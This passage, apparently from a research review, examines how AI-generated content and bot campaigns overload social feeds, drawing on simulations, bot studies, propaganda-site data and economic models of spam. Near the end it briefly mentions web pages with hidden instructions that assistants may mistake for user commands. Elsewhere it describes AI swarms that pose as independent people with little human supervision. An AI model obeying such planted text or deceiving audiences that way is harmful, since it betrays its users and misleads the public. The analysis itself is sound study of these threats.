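When agents preferred familiar topics, these tactics worked very well in networks of small groups with some links between them, which resemble human social networks. The liar's reputation for honesty often exceeded 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it always lied. An equally dishonest agent without these tactics typically reached about 0.4. When agents chose topics at random, the liar's reputation fell to around 0.1. It still took part in as many conversations, but the other agents spent more of their time learning about one another.

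In the same kind of network, the liar's average reputation fell even when only a quarter of the agents chose topics at random, and those agents judged the liar most accurately. In networks where agents were connected in long chains, the share of agents who chose topics at random made little difference.

The simulation offers weak support for advising people to follow more topics. The main problem is that its agents discuss only one another's honesty, so any new topic helps them decide whom to trust, which isn't true of most topics in a real feed. Adding more agents wouldn't solve this.

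The simulated agents also get unusually good evidence of lying. Each lie has a 10% chance of exposing the speaker, so an agent that hears 22 lies has a 90% chance of catching at least one. A convincing AI-generated video may contain no sign that it is fake. Kainz and colleagues describe their results as "conceptual mechanisms rather than direct empirical predictions", and these mechanisms are worth testing in an experiment with people. They also warn that attempts to broaden people's conversations can backfire, particularly when the topics involve morality or identity.

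### Bots on Twitter in 2016 and 2017

Evidence from real networks predates modern language models. For *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) collected 13.6 million tweets with links to 120 low-credibility sources between May 2016 and March 2017. They used the machine-learning tool Botometer to estimate which accounts were controlled by software, known as bots.

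In a sample of accounts that shared these links, Botometer classified 6% as bots. These bots posted 31% of the sample's tweets with such links, so the average bot posted about seven times as many as the average human account. Among the accounts that shared the most, 33% were probably bots. Some accounts posted the same article hundreds or thousands of times, so a θ of 64 is plausible for the most active ones.

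Bots were especially common among accounts that shared an article in the first few seconds after it appeared. They also tended to mention people with many followers. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that linked to the same false claim about illegal votes. Results from SimSoM suggest that targeting people with many followers isn't the best way to lower quality across a whole network, but the operators may have had other aims or been wrong about what works.

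People did most of the retweeting, and they retweeted bots as often as they retweeted other people. This suggests that the bots reached a human audience, but it doesn't show how far the articles would have spread without them. Bots may share early because software reacts quickly, and people might have shared the same articles anyway. Botometer also misclassifies some accounts, and the researchers could count tweets but not views.

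In the SimSoM model, a tenfold increase in reshares came with about six times as many views for inauthentic messages, but fewer than four times as many for real users' posts. If real networks behave similarly, comparing share counts would understate how much faster views grow for manipulated messages as they become popular.

### AI-generated misinformation on X

In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) studied 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025, with data on how many views they received. Each post had a Community Note, a user-written correction, that other users with differing viewpoints had rated as helpful. Based on the notes, a language model classified 6,024 of the posts (7.3%) as containing AI-generated content.

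| Characteristic | AI-generated | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an image | 54% | 43% |
| Contains a video | 33% | 26% |
| About entertainment | 19% | 10% |
| About politics | 39% | 47% |
| About health | 4% | 11% |
| Low believability | 77% | 62% |
| Average followers of the account | 596,000 | 882,000 |

AI-generated posts received 40% more views on average than the others and accounted for about 10% of the views in the sample. After adjustment for topic, media type, followers and other characteristics, they still received 12% more views, 16% more reposts and 19% more likes. Most of the original gap in views therefore probably reflects what the posts were about and who posted them.

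A language model that had been told each post was misleading rated how believable the posts were, although human coders mostly agreed with its judgements. More believable posts tended to get fewer likes and views. This fits SimSoM's assumption that appeal and quality are separate, since people seem willing to share an entertaining fake without finding it very convincing.

The sample probably leaves out the most convincing fakes, because a post counted as AI-generated only if users noticed the AI content and mentioned it in a note. This could make AI-generated misinformation look less believable than it is. People are also more likely to write notes on widely seen posts, so the sample probably misses misleading posts with few views too. For both reasons, the 7.3% isn't an estimate of how much misinformation on X is AI-generated.

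Drolsbach and colleagues conclude that AI-generated misinformation tends to come from smaller accounts, though these accounts still averaged 596,000 followers, probably because a few very popular ones raised the average. The study shows that AI-generated misinformation can reach an audience, including through well-established accounts. However, it didn't identify which accounts were inauthentic, so it can't show what coordinated flooding adds.

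### A propaganda site before and after adopting a language model

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a site run by a Russian influence campaign that posed as an American news outlet and invented its journalists. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from other sites and replaced those sites' names with DC Weekly's. On 20 September, they began using an OpenAI language model to rewrite articles with a political slant. Investigators could date the change because the operators sometimes accidentally published the model's notes about its instructions.

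The study covered 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in an earlier, busier period. Output had dropped in the two months before the change, so using those months as the baseline would have exaggerated the increase. The articles also covered a wider range of topics, drawing on Fox News and translated Russian state media.

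To test persuasion, the team asked 880 Americans to read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the change. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance. Readers found the site about equally credible in both cases.

For this site, a language model therefore seems to have increased output without an obvious loss of quality. The operators may have made other changes at the same time, such as hiring more staff, so the model may not be the only cause. The survey covered only 20 articles on one subject. Participants had to read them, so the survey can't show whether the extra articles attracted more readers.

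The extra articles may not have needed many readers. Wack and colleagues think they served mainly to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper, so that its invented stories would seem credible. One such story falsely claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. SimSoM models flooding as sharing one message many times, so it doesn't cover DC Weekly's method of surrounding a few false stories with large numbers of routine articles.

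### AI swarms

In January 2026, *Science* published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, in which 22 researchers, including Schroeder, Cha, Menczer, Pennycook and Rand, warn about a more advanced threat. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue shared goals and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. The agents can also work across several platforms. Older bots could often be detected because they posted identical messages at the same time, but each agent in a swarm could write in its own style and post on its own schedule.

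If these agents could hold friendly conversations for months, they might gain the real followers that appear valuable in SimSoM. They could also create a false impression that many people had independently reached the same conclusion.

The article presents these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments respond. Schroeder and colleagues cite SimSoM when they say that AI agents can infiltrate communities and win followers, but SimSoM doesn't test whether agents can do this. Its researchers set the level of infiltration before each simulation starts, so the model shows only what happens once inauthentic accounts have followers.

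Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, which the article cites, shows how hard it is to reach people. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or voter turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI can overcome the cost and speed limits of an operation run by people. That would help future campaigns if the 2016 one failed because it was too small or too slow to adapt, but it would help less if most people weren't interested in its posts.

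An October follow-up by some of the same researchers gives a more cautious account of current practice. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, report no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They distinguish four levels of automation:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. People direct many accounts with different AI-generated identities.
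3. AI agents coordinate and adapt their messages with less supervision.
4. AI agents also change the campaign's intermediate goals and divide up the work themselves.

DC Weekly was at the first level. The US Justice Department (2024) disrupted what may have been a second-level operation when it searched 968 accounts that Russian actors had used in an "AI-enhanced" bot farm. The Jerusalem Post reports that a New York Times investigation found groups in China, Iran and Israel using open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous bots. This could be a third-level operation, but bots that post on their own don't necessarily coordinate or learn from people's reactions. The investigation is evidence that automation has advanced beyond writing assistance, but it doesn't necessarily contradict the statement about fully autonomous swarms.

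The number of accounts can also be a misleading guide to a campaign's size. Moon (2026), in *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center sentiments*, reports that X found 200,000 inauthentic Chinese accounts. Only about 200 of them reportedly focused on opposing AI data centres, and neither number measures how many people saw the accounts' posts.

The evidence so far suggests that these campaigns reach small audiences. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, a 2025 report from a company that investigates influence campaigns, found that operations using AI produced large amounts of low-quality content but got little engagement from real users. CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), a summary of a talk by the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, reports little evidence that such campaigns have major effects or that language models have amplified propaganda. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*,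 DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but says that whether they change public opinion is still uncertain.

Investigators can study only the campaigns they discover, which may be the clumsier ones. They would miss a swarm that successfully imitated ordinary users. This possibility is a reason to keep looking, but it isn't evidence that such swarms exist.

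The earliest successful campaigns may combine AI with real people. The October follow-up predicts that such hybrid operations will come before fully autonomous ones, because people can contribute local knowledge and credible accounts. An influencer who posts AI-written messages already has followers, so the operator doesn't have to attract followers to a fake account. Detecting inauthentic accounts would be less effective against these campaigns.

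### Which predictions researchers have tested

| Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Language models let propagandists publish more without losing credibility | Supported by data from one website and a survey experiment |
| Gaining followers does more harm than posting more | Simulation; indirect evidence from Twitter |
| Targeting influential users does less harm overall than gaining followers at random | Simulation only |
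| Paying attention to more topics protects people from a persistent liar | Simulation only |
| Autonomous AI swarms can win followers and change opinions | No clear evidence from real campaigns |

Truong and colleagues point out that SimSoM can reproduce one pattern seen on Twitter, where false claims sometimes spread further than true ones. This is only a weak test, because either infiltration or deception can make low-quality messages spread further in the model, so we can't tell from the pattern which was responsible on Twitter.

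Shao and colleagues came closer to testing whether followers matter more than volume. They removed accounts one at a time from a map of who had retweeted whom and measured how much of the low-credibility content remained. Removing the most influential accounts reduced it the most, while removing the most active ones did less to reduce the number of articles. This agrees with SimSoM, but they measured influence by how often others had retweeted an account, so removing influential accounts was bound to remove many retweets. Most of the influential accounts also probably belonged to people.

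A platform that discovers a network of inauthentic accounts could run a better test by first removing a random half of them, then comparing the feeds of users who had followed the removed accounts with the feeds of users who had followed the others. If SimSoM is right, removing an account with many real followers should improve people's feeds more than removing one that posts constantly to a small audience. Platforms already have the follower and view records this test requires, which outside researchers usually lack.

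## Where overload models fail for machine-generated volume

Automated senders and current platforms break six assumptions behind the spreading models of Weng, Qiu and their colleagues. SimSoM shares several of these assumptions. Some of the six make the models overestimate harm, so correcting them all wouldn't simply raise the estimates.

### Accounts that post without reading

In Qiu and colleagues' model, every account that posts also has a feed and spends some of its turns resharing other people's posts, usually the better ones. An automated account can post all day without reading a feed or resharing anyone else's posts.

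Machine posts can lower the share of good posts in feeds even if they are no worse than people's new posts. Suppose people post something new half the time and reshare the other half, half of their new posts are good, and a good post is four times as likely to be reshared as a poor one. Under Notarmuzi and Castellano's equation, 70% of the posts in people's feeds are good. Now add machine accounts that reach the same feeds and post as often as people post and reshare combined. If half of the machines' posts are good, the share of good posts in feeds falls to 59%, because people's choices now account for less of what circulates. If all the machines' posts are poor, it falls to 28%.

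The models also assume that overload slows every sender. Overloaded Twitter users forwarded a smaller fraction of the tweets they received, but a campaign's automated accounts can keep sharing its posts however crowded the network becomes. Human attention still limits how far the posts spread beyond those accounts.

In the spreading models, overload is a side effect of many people posting, but some senders may want readers to be overloaded. *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2013) models senders who try to control what a decision-maker pays attention to. Competition between them can leave the decision-maker knowing less, and a single sender may cause overload on purpose. For example, a company could hide one damaging fact in 300 pages of accurate but trivial detail, without needing anyone to believe anything false. A language model could write those pages in minutes.

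The assumption can also exaggerate harm. In the models, each share puts a message in front of another reader. If 1,000 automated accounts follow one another and all share a post, its share count rises by 1,000, but no person has seen it. The fraudulent streams on Deezer similarly add to a track's total without adding listeners.

### Feeds filled with strangers' posts

The models fill each feed with posts from followed accounts, roughly in order of arrival, but large platforms have moved away from this design. In an antitrust ruling, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Americans spend 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram viewing content from friends. They spend most of their Instagram time on Reels, short videos that come entirely from accounts they haven't friended or followed. On TikTok, more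 than 70% of users' time goes to the For You feed, which an algorithm fills according to their interests.

The Facebook and Instagram figures come from Meta's data for January 2025. Meta had a reason to emphasise the change, because it was arguing that its apps compete with TikTok and YouTube, not only with other networks of friends. People also follow celebrities, newspapers and shops, so followed accounts must take up more of their time than friends do.

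How a platform fills the feed can matter more than how much a machine posts. Suppose a user follows 99 people who each post five times a day and one machine account that posts 100 times. In a chronological feed, the machine supplies 100 of the 595 posts, or 17%. If the feed shows one post per account, the machine supplies 1%. If a recommender instead draws evenly from a pool of posts that is 90% machine-made, 90% of the feed is machine-made, no matter whom the user follows. A feed that takes half its posts from the chronological list and half from the pool would be 53% machine-made.

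Recommenders don't give every post an equal chance of being shown. To bring the machine-made share down from 90% to 17%, the recommender would have to show each machine-made post about a forty-fifth as often as a human-made one. Whether it does depends on how it scores posts.

X published the code for its For You feed on 20 January 2026, as Elon Musk had promised, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the description accompanying a May update, X (2026) says a model based on Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, scores posts from both followed accounts and strangers by predicting how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions. Predicted likes, replies and reposts raise a post's score, while predicted blocks, mutes and reports lower it, and none of the 15 predictions is about whether the post is true.

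X also takes two steps that would weaken the kinds of flooding the models describe. It lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, which would limit the machine account that posts 100 times a day. It also removes posts the user has already seen and repeated reposts of the same content. In SimSoM, by contrast, sharing one message 64 times makes followers much more likely to pick it.

But the rule on repeated authors applies to accounts, and one operator can run many. If the machine's 100 posts came from 100 accounts, each account would have only one post. In a chronological feed, a user would have to follow all 100 accounts to see every post, but a recommender can show the posts to people who follow none of them. The models therefore overstate the harm from one prolific account and understate the harm from many accounts with few followers.

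### One claim in a thousand wordings

Qiu and colleagues' model treats every meme as a separate item, with its own quality and popularity. A language model can turn one false claim into 1,000 differently worded posts. If each post gets 20 shares, the claim gets 20,000 in total, but a true report with 5,000 shares would still rank far above every one of those posts. The model would also overstate diversity, because it would count the 1,000 versions of the claim as different memes.

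Rewording a message also gives a manipulator more chances for it to go viral. If each of 1,000 versions has a one in 1,000 chance of going viral, and the versions succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one does is 63%. In practice, the chance would probably be lower because the versions would partly compete for the same readers.

Readers may take differently worded posts as confirmation from different people. Suppose a reader thinks a rumour has a 10% chance of being true, then sees three posts that confirm it. If the three authors found out independently, and each was four times as likely to confirm a true rumour as a false one, the chance rises to 88%. If all three posts come from an operator who would publish them whether or not the rumour was true, it stays at 10%. A reader who mistakes the operator for three independent authors would be far too confident in the rumour,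 though many readers would give less weight to posts from unfamiliar accounts.

Platforms can miss this kind of repetition too. X scores each post without comparing it with the other candidates, partly so that it can store and reuse the scores. Twenty versions of a claim could therefore all score well for the same user. X's duplicate filters check for the same post, repeated reposts and several branches of one conversation, so reworded versions from separate accounts would pass them, though X's spam classifiers might still catch some.

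In their survey *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience*, Google researchers Chung, Chaddha and colleagues (2026) favour looking for suspicious behaviour, because varied wording can hide a campaign from searches for repeated phrases. One method groups accounts that have similar characteristics and promote similar stories, and another looks for unusual bursts of posts on a topic. Software can also represent each post's meaning as a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings have similar numbers even if they share few words.

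A platform could use such groups to give each claim one place in a feed. However, hundreds of people who have just felt an earthquake will also post similar messages within minutes, and their agreement is real evidence. The platform would need to know whether the authors are independent, which is harder than finding that their posts agree. Models that treat reworded posts as unrelated understate harm, mainly because they leave out the false impression of agreement that these posts create.

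### When quality and selectivity change together

In the models by Weng and Qiu, people give their feeds the same amount of attention however bad the feeds become. In reality, they might become more selective or stop looking for anything good. *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, February 2026) lets both content providers and consumers adapt. In its model, *m* providers each publish one item per period, and *n* consumers each have time for a fraction σ of the items.

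Providers choose to make either a good item at a cost *E* or a poor one at no cost, and earn a reward *r* for each view. Consumers choose either to be selective, at a search cost *S*, or to view items at random. A good item gives a consumer *b* more benefit than a poor one. A share *x* of providers make good items, and a share *y* of consumers are selective.

Suppose first that there are enough good items to fill a selective consumer's time, so *x* is at least σ. The extra payoffs are then:

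gain from making good items = *rn*σ*y*/*x* − *E*

gain from being selective = *m*σ(1 − *x*)*b* − *S*

In the first line, effort is more worthwhile when more consumers are selective and fewer providers compete for their views. In the second line, every consumer views *m*σ items. A fraction 1 − *x* of a random viewer's items are poor, and a selective viewer replaces each of these with a good one.

If good items are scarcer than that (*x* is below σ), selective consumers view all of them and fill the rest of their time with poor ones:

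gain from making good items = *rny*(1 − σ)/(1 − *x*) − *E*

gain from being selective = *mx*(1 − σ)*b* − *S*

People then copy whatever pays better. The shares change according to two replicator equations, which biologists also use to describe how successful traits spread:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*) × gain from making good items

d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*) × gain from being selective

The benefit of being selective, before subtracting the search cost *S*, is greatest when *x* equals σ, where it is *m*σ(1 − σ)*b*. If this maximum is less than *S*, searching is never worthwhile, so consumers stop being selective, effort no longer earns extra views, and both shares fall to zero. Chujyo and colleagues call this collapse. Paying providers more can't prevent it, because the condition doesn't include *r* or *E*.

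If searching can be worthwhile, two other outcomes are possible. One is the coexistence regime, which occurs when *S*/(*m*σ*b*) + *rn*σ/*E* is more than 1. Good and poor items both survive, as do selective and random consumers. When quality falls, searching becomes more worthwhile, so more consumers become selective and providers have a reason to improve. Once good items are common, searching is less worthwhile and fewer consumers are selective. These swings shrink until *x* settles at 1 − *S*/(*m*σ*b*) and *y* at *Ex*/(*rn*σ).

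If the sum is less than 1 and *E* is less than *rn*, the model can reach the boundary regime. In that regime, all consumers are selective, but making good items takes too much effort for every provider to do it, and *x* settles at *rn*σ/*E*.

The researchers illustrate each regime with a set of values. The long-run shares below follow from their formulas.

| Regime | Values | Good items (*x*) | Selective consumers (*y*) |
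|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | *m* = 20, *n* = 100, σ = 0.5, *r* = 1, *b* = 1, *S* = 10, *E* = 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Boundary | *m* = 1, *n* = 10, σ = 0.5, *r* = 0.12, *b* = 10, *S* = 1, *E* = 1 | 60% | 100% |
| Coexistence | *m* = 20, *n* = 100, σ = 0.5, *r* = 1, *b* = 3, *S* = 2, *E* = 2 | 93% | 4% |

In the last row, a few demanding consumers keep quality high for everyone else. This result depends on values the researchers chose to illustrate the regime, not to match a real platform.

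Collapse remains possible in all three regimes, because searching finds little when almost nobody makes good items, and good items earn nothing extra when almost nobody searches. With the coexistence values, the shares of good items and selective consumers recover from a wide range of low starting points, but not if both are close enough to zero. The boundary regime is more fragile and needs a substantial starting share of good items or selective consumers. Chujyo and colleagues conclude that lasting quality doesn't depend on favourable starting conditions, which seems too strong given that collapse is always stable.

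The model also leaves out the change that matters most here, a rise in how much each provider publishes. Each provider publishes one item, so the volume can't grow unless the number of providers does. And because consumers view a fixed fraction of all items, ten times as many items would mean ten times as much viewing. More realistically, a person has time for a fixed number of items, however many there are.

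Adding poor items to a platform gives people a stronger reason to be selective. Suppose a platform has 20 items, ten of them good, and each good item is worth one unit more than a poor one. A viewer who picks ten at random will see five good ones on average, so a viewer who picks only the good ones gains five more units, before subtracting the effort of searching. If machines add 180 poor items, the random viewer will see only half a good item on average, and the selective viewer's gain rises to 9.5 units.

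The result then depends on how much effort searching takes. If it takes 0.2 units per item on the platform, the total rises from four to 40, and nobody searches. If a good filter keeps the total at four, searching is more worthwhile than before. Chujyo and colleagues tentatively suggest that generative AI could push platforms towards collapse by making good items harder to find. That depends on whether search tools improve as fast as volume grows.

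Generative AI could also narrow the difference consumers notice between good and poor items. If AI-made cartoons become nearly as enjoyable as others, *b* falls and people have less reason to search, but they also lose less by not searching. A reader who believes false news, however, doesn't notice the loss. The model assumes that consumers who search can recognise quality, which is doubtful for a convincing fake.

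Chujyo and colleagues didn't test the model with data. In the Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment, readers who discovered how badly they recognised AI images visited a trusted newspaper more often, which is some evidence that people can become more selective. Models with fixed attention overestimate harm if most people respond that way, and underestimate it if most people give up.

### How cheap messages crowd out valuable ones

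The spreading models set the flow of new posts in advance, so they can't show what happens when sending becomes cheaper. Economists have studied this with junk mail and spam. In *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, Van Zandt (2004) observes that as messages become cheaper to produce and transmit, receivers become the main bottleneck. A charge on sending shifts some of the screening from receivers to senders, who already know what their messages contain.

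In *Information Congestion*, Anderson and de Palma (2008) describe a receiver who opens messages at random and stops when opening another isn't worth the effort. Each sender compares the cost of sending a message with the profit if it is read, multiplied by the chance that it will be. Any sender can use the receiver's attention, and senders don't consider that each extra message lowers everyone else's chance of being read, so they send too many.

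Suppose 1,000 firms could each send a household one leaflet. If the household reads it, the firm makes a profit of between $0 and $1, with the firms spread evenly over that range. The household reads 200 leaflets no matter how many arrive. In the middle column, a leaflet costs one cent to send. In the last column, there is an additional charge of 19 cents.

| | No charge | 19-cent charge |
|---|---|---|
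| Leaflets sent | 952 | 500 |
| Chance that each is read | 21% | 40% |
| Average profit per leaflet read | 52 cents | 75 cents |
| Total profit after sending costs, before the charge | $95 | $145 |

The charge discourages firms with little to gain, so the household's 200 readings go to leaflets that earn more. The firms pay $95 in charges and keep $50, less than they had without the charge. But if the $95 is split equally among all 1,000 firms, whether or not they send anything, no firm is worse off than before, and nearly all are better off.

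This example agrees with Van Zandt's result that when communication is cheap, a tax on messages can benefit all senders if they get the revenue back in equal, fixed payments. He found that all senders can gain even without refunds if they know enough about the receivers. Each sender then stops writing to people who are unlikely to be interested and faces less competition for the attention of people who are likely to be.

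A small charge for sending messages can also benefit receivers. In Anderson and de Palma's model, if the messages that earn the most are also the most useful to the receiver, the charge raises the average quality of the mail, and the receiver opens more of it. The main results still hold if receivers first sort their mail by what is on the envelope, much as users filter a feed by simple cues.

The opposite can happen when profit and usefulness conflict. Suppose a fraudster earns $1 each time someone reads a message, while a neighbourhood group earns ten cents for a far more useful one. The fraudster can still afford to send messages when the chance of being read is too low for the group to cover its costs. Anderson and de Palma call this "Gresham's law of junk mail", after the saying that bad money drives out good. In the extreme case, people expect only worthless messages and stop opening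 any. Anderson and de Palma cite an estimate that excessive spam caused 16% of email address changes.

Refusing all messages also hurts honest senders. In the model, more people join a do-not-call list than is best for society, because they consider their own annoyance but not what honest callers lose. Withdrawing from a feed could similarly hurt honest people who post there.

### Posting fees and limits

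Bill Gates suggested charging about a cent for each email. According to Anderson and de Palma, one network of 35,000 hijacked computers could send 10 billion spam messages a day. At a cent each, those messages would cost $100 million a day, while someone who sent 20 emails would pay 20 cents. But the bill might go to the owners of the hijacked computers, and a fee on social media posts would have the same problem with hijacked accounts.

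At one cent per post, a person posting five times a day would pay about $18 a year, and a machine account posting 100 times a day would pay $365. That could put many producers of AI slop out of business if they earn only a few cents per post. A political campaign with 500 such accounts would pay about $183,000 a year, which a government could easily afford. A fee favors senders who place a high value on reaching an audience, and a determined manipulator may value that more than a local reporter does.

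Fees would also improve targeting less than they do in Van Zandt's model, where a sender facing a charge chooses recipients more carefully. When a recommender chooses the audience, the sender can only decide whether to post.

Other proposals try to charge only for unwanted messages. Anderson and de Palma describe one by Van Alstyne and colleagues, in which senders put down a deposit and get it back only if the recipient likes the message. This favours useful messages over merely profitable ones, but it would work less well against false stories that people enjoy. If recipients kept the forfeited deposits, they would also have a reason to complain about honest messages.

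Limiting every account to five posts a day would cut the machine's share of the chronological feed from 17% to 1% without charging anyone. To regain the 17%, its operator would have to persuade the user to follow 20 accounts instead of one. In a recommended feed, the user needn't follow any of them, so a limit helps there only if opening another account is difficult or expensive. The limit would also stop a reporter covering a flood from posting more than five updates a day.

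Withholding payment from people who post for money should have the same effect as charging them a fee. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) says the company withholds payment for streams it detects as fraudulent. Even so, AI uploads grew from almost 75,000 a day in April to about 90,000 in June. Uploaders may have other motives or earn money from the same tracks on other services. In July, Deezer announced that it would also delete AI tracks used for fraud and those nobody had streamed for six months. Deleting unplayed tracks shrinks the catalogue but has little effect on what people hear.

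Models that ignore the cost of sending messages understate harm as that cost falls, because they leave out new senders who find even a tiny audience worthwhile. Fees and limits could discourage many of these senders but are poorly suited to stopping well-funded manipulators.

### Filters that read before people do

In the spreading models, only people choose among messages, and any message sent to a feed may be seen. On most platforms, software now removes or demotes many messages before users choose among them. X uses classifiers to detect spam, categorize posts and enforce its policies, and does a final check for spam and violent material after ranking. According to Wendel's October press release, Deezer has kept more than 42 million AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations since launching its detector. Users should also be able to exclude such tracks from searches by the end of 2026.

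Filters like these can greatly reduce overload. If 1,000 posts arrive, half of them false, and a filter removes 90% of the false posts and 5% of the true ones, the user is left with 525 posts, of which about 9.5% are false. Models that omit the filter would overestimate the harm.

However, a filter's accuracy is difficult to know. Deezer claims to filter out 99.9% of AI-generated music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). At 90,000 AI tracks a day, that would leave about 90 undetected. Deezer can test its detector on tracks of known origin, but it can't count the AI tracks it misses among real uploads, particularly those from new generators. The claim also omits false positives. If the detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of 80,000 human-made tracks a day, 80 would lose their place in recommendations. In Kim and colleagues' portrait test, the model that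 missed no AI-generated faces made this kind of mistake far more often.

AI assistants summarise messages as well as choosing among them. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, compare this to the children's game in which a message changes as players whisper it to one another. A summary may contain subtle errors, or quote a source exactly but leave out the context. The assistant can cite its sources, but few users are likely to check them. The chapter also warns that people who rely on summaries may become worse at judging sources. These are arguments about what could happen, not measurements, and assistants have improved since 2024.

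People who share a filter also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 30% chance of believing a given false claim, so that about 300 believe it. If they all use an assistant that lets through 5% of false claims, and they believe everything it passes, the average number of believers per claim falls to 50. But that average comes from one claim in 20 convincing all 1,000 people while the rest convince nobody. Without the assistant, people who believed a false claim would probably have had friends who doubted it.

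Manipulators can exploit this by writing for the filter. Mitra and colleagues describe web pages with hidden instructions that an assistant may mistake for commands from its user. They also suggest that a website owner could use a similar language model to predict how a search engine will rate a page, then rewrite the page until the rating improves. X's May release included a small, trained version of its recommendation model that anyone can run, so a manipulator could try something similar with posts. The full system may score posts differently, but even a rough estimate could help someone choose among 1,000 versions. However, keeping the code secret would also make it harder for outside researchers to find weaknesses.

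Summaries could also reduce the reward for good content. Someone who reads a summary may never visit the original page, so the publisher loses a view and the search engine loses a click that would have shown the page was useful. In Chujyo and colleagues' model, an assistant that summarizes pages lowers the search cost *S*, which helps to prevent collapse, but it may also lower the reward *r*, which would give publishers less reason to produce good reports.

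### The direction of each error

| Assumption | How it fails | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Every sender is also a reader with limited time | Automated accounts can post constantly without reading or selecting anything | Understates harm if the accounts reach people; overstates reach if their audience is also automated |
| Posts arrive from followed accounts, roughly by recency | Recommenders fill much of the feed with posts from strangers | Overstates harm from one prolific account; understates harm from many accounts with few followers |
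| Messages are independent | One claim can appear in many wordings and look like agreement | Understates harm |
| Attention and selectivity are fixed | People may become more selective or give up | Overstates harm if good content stays easy to find; understates it if searching becomes too costly |
| Sending costs play no part | Cheap posting attracts senders with little to gain from each reader | Understates harm as costs fall |
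| Only people filter | Classifiers, recommenders and assistants process messages first | Overstates harm if these filters are accurate; understates it if many people share the same mistakes |
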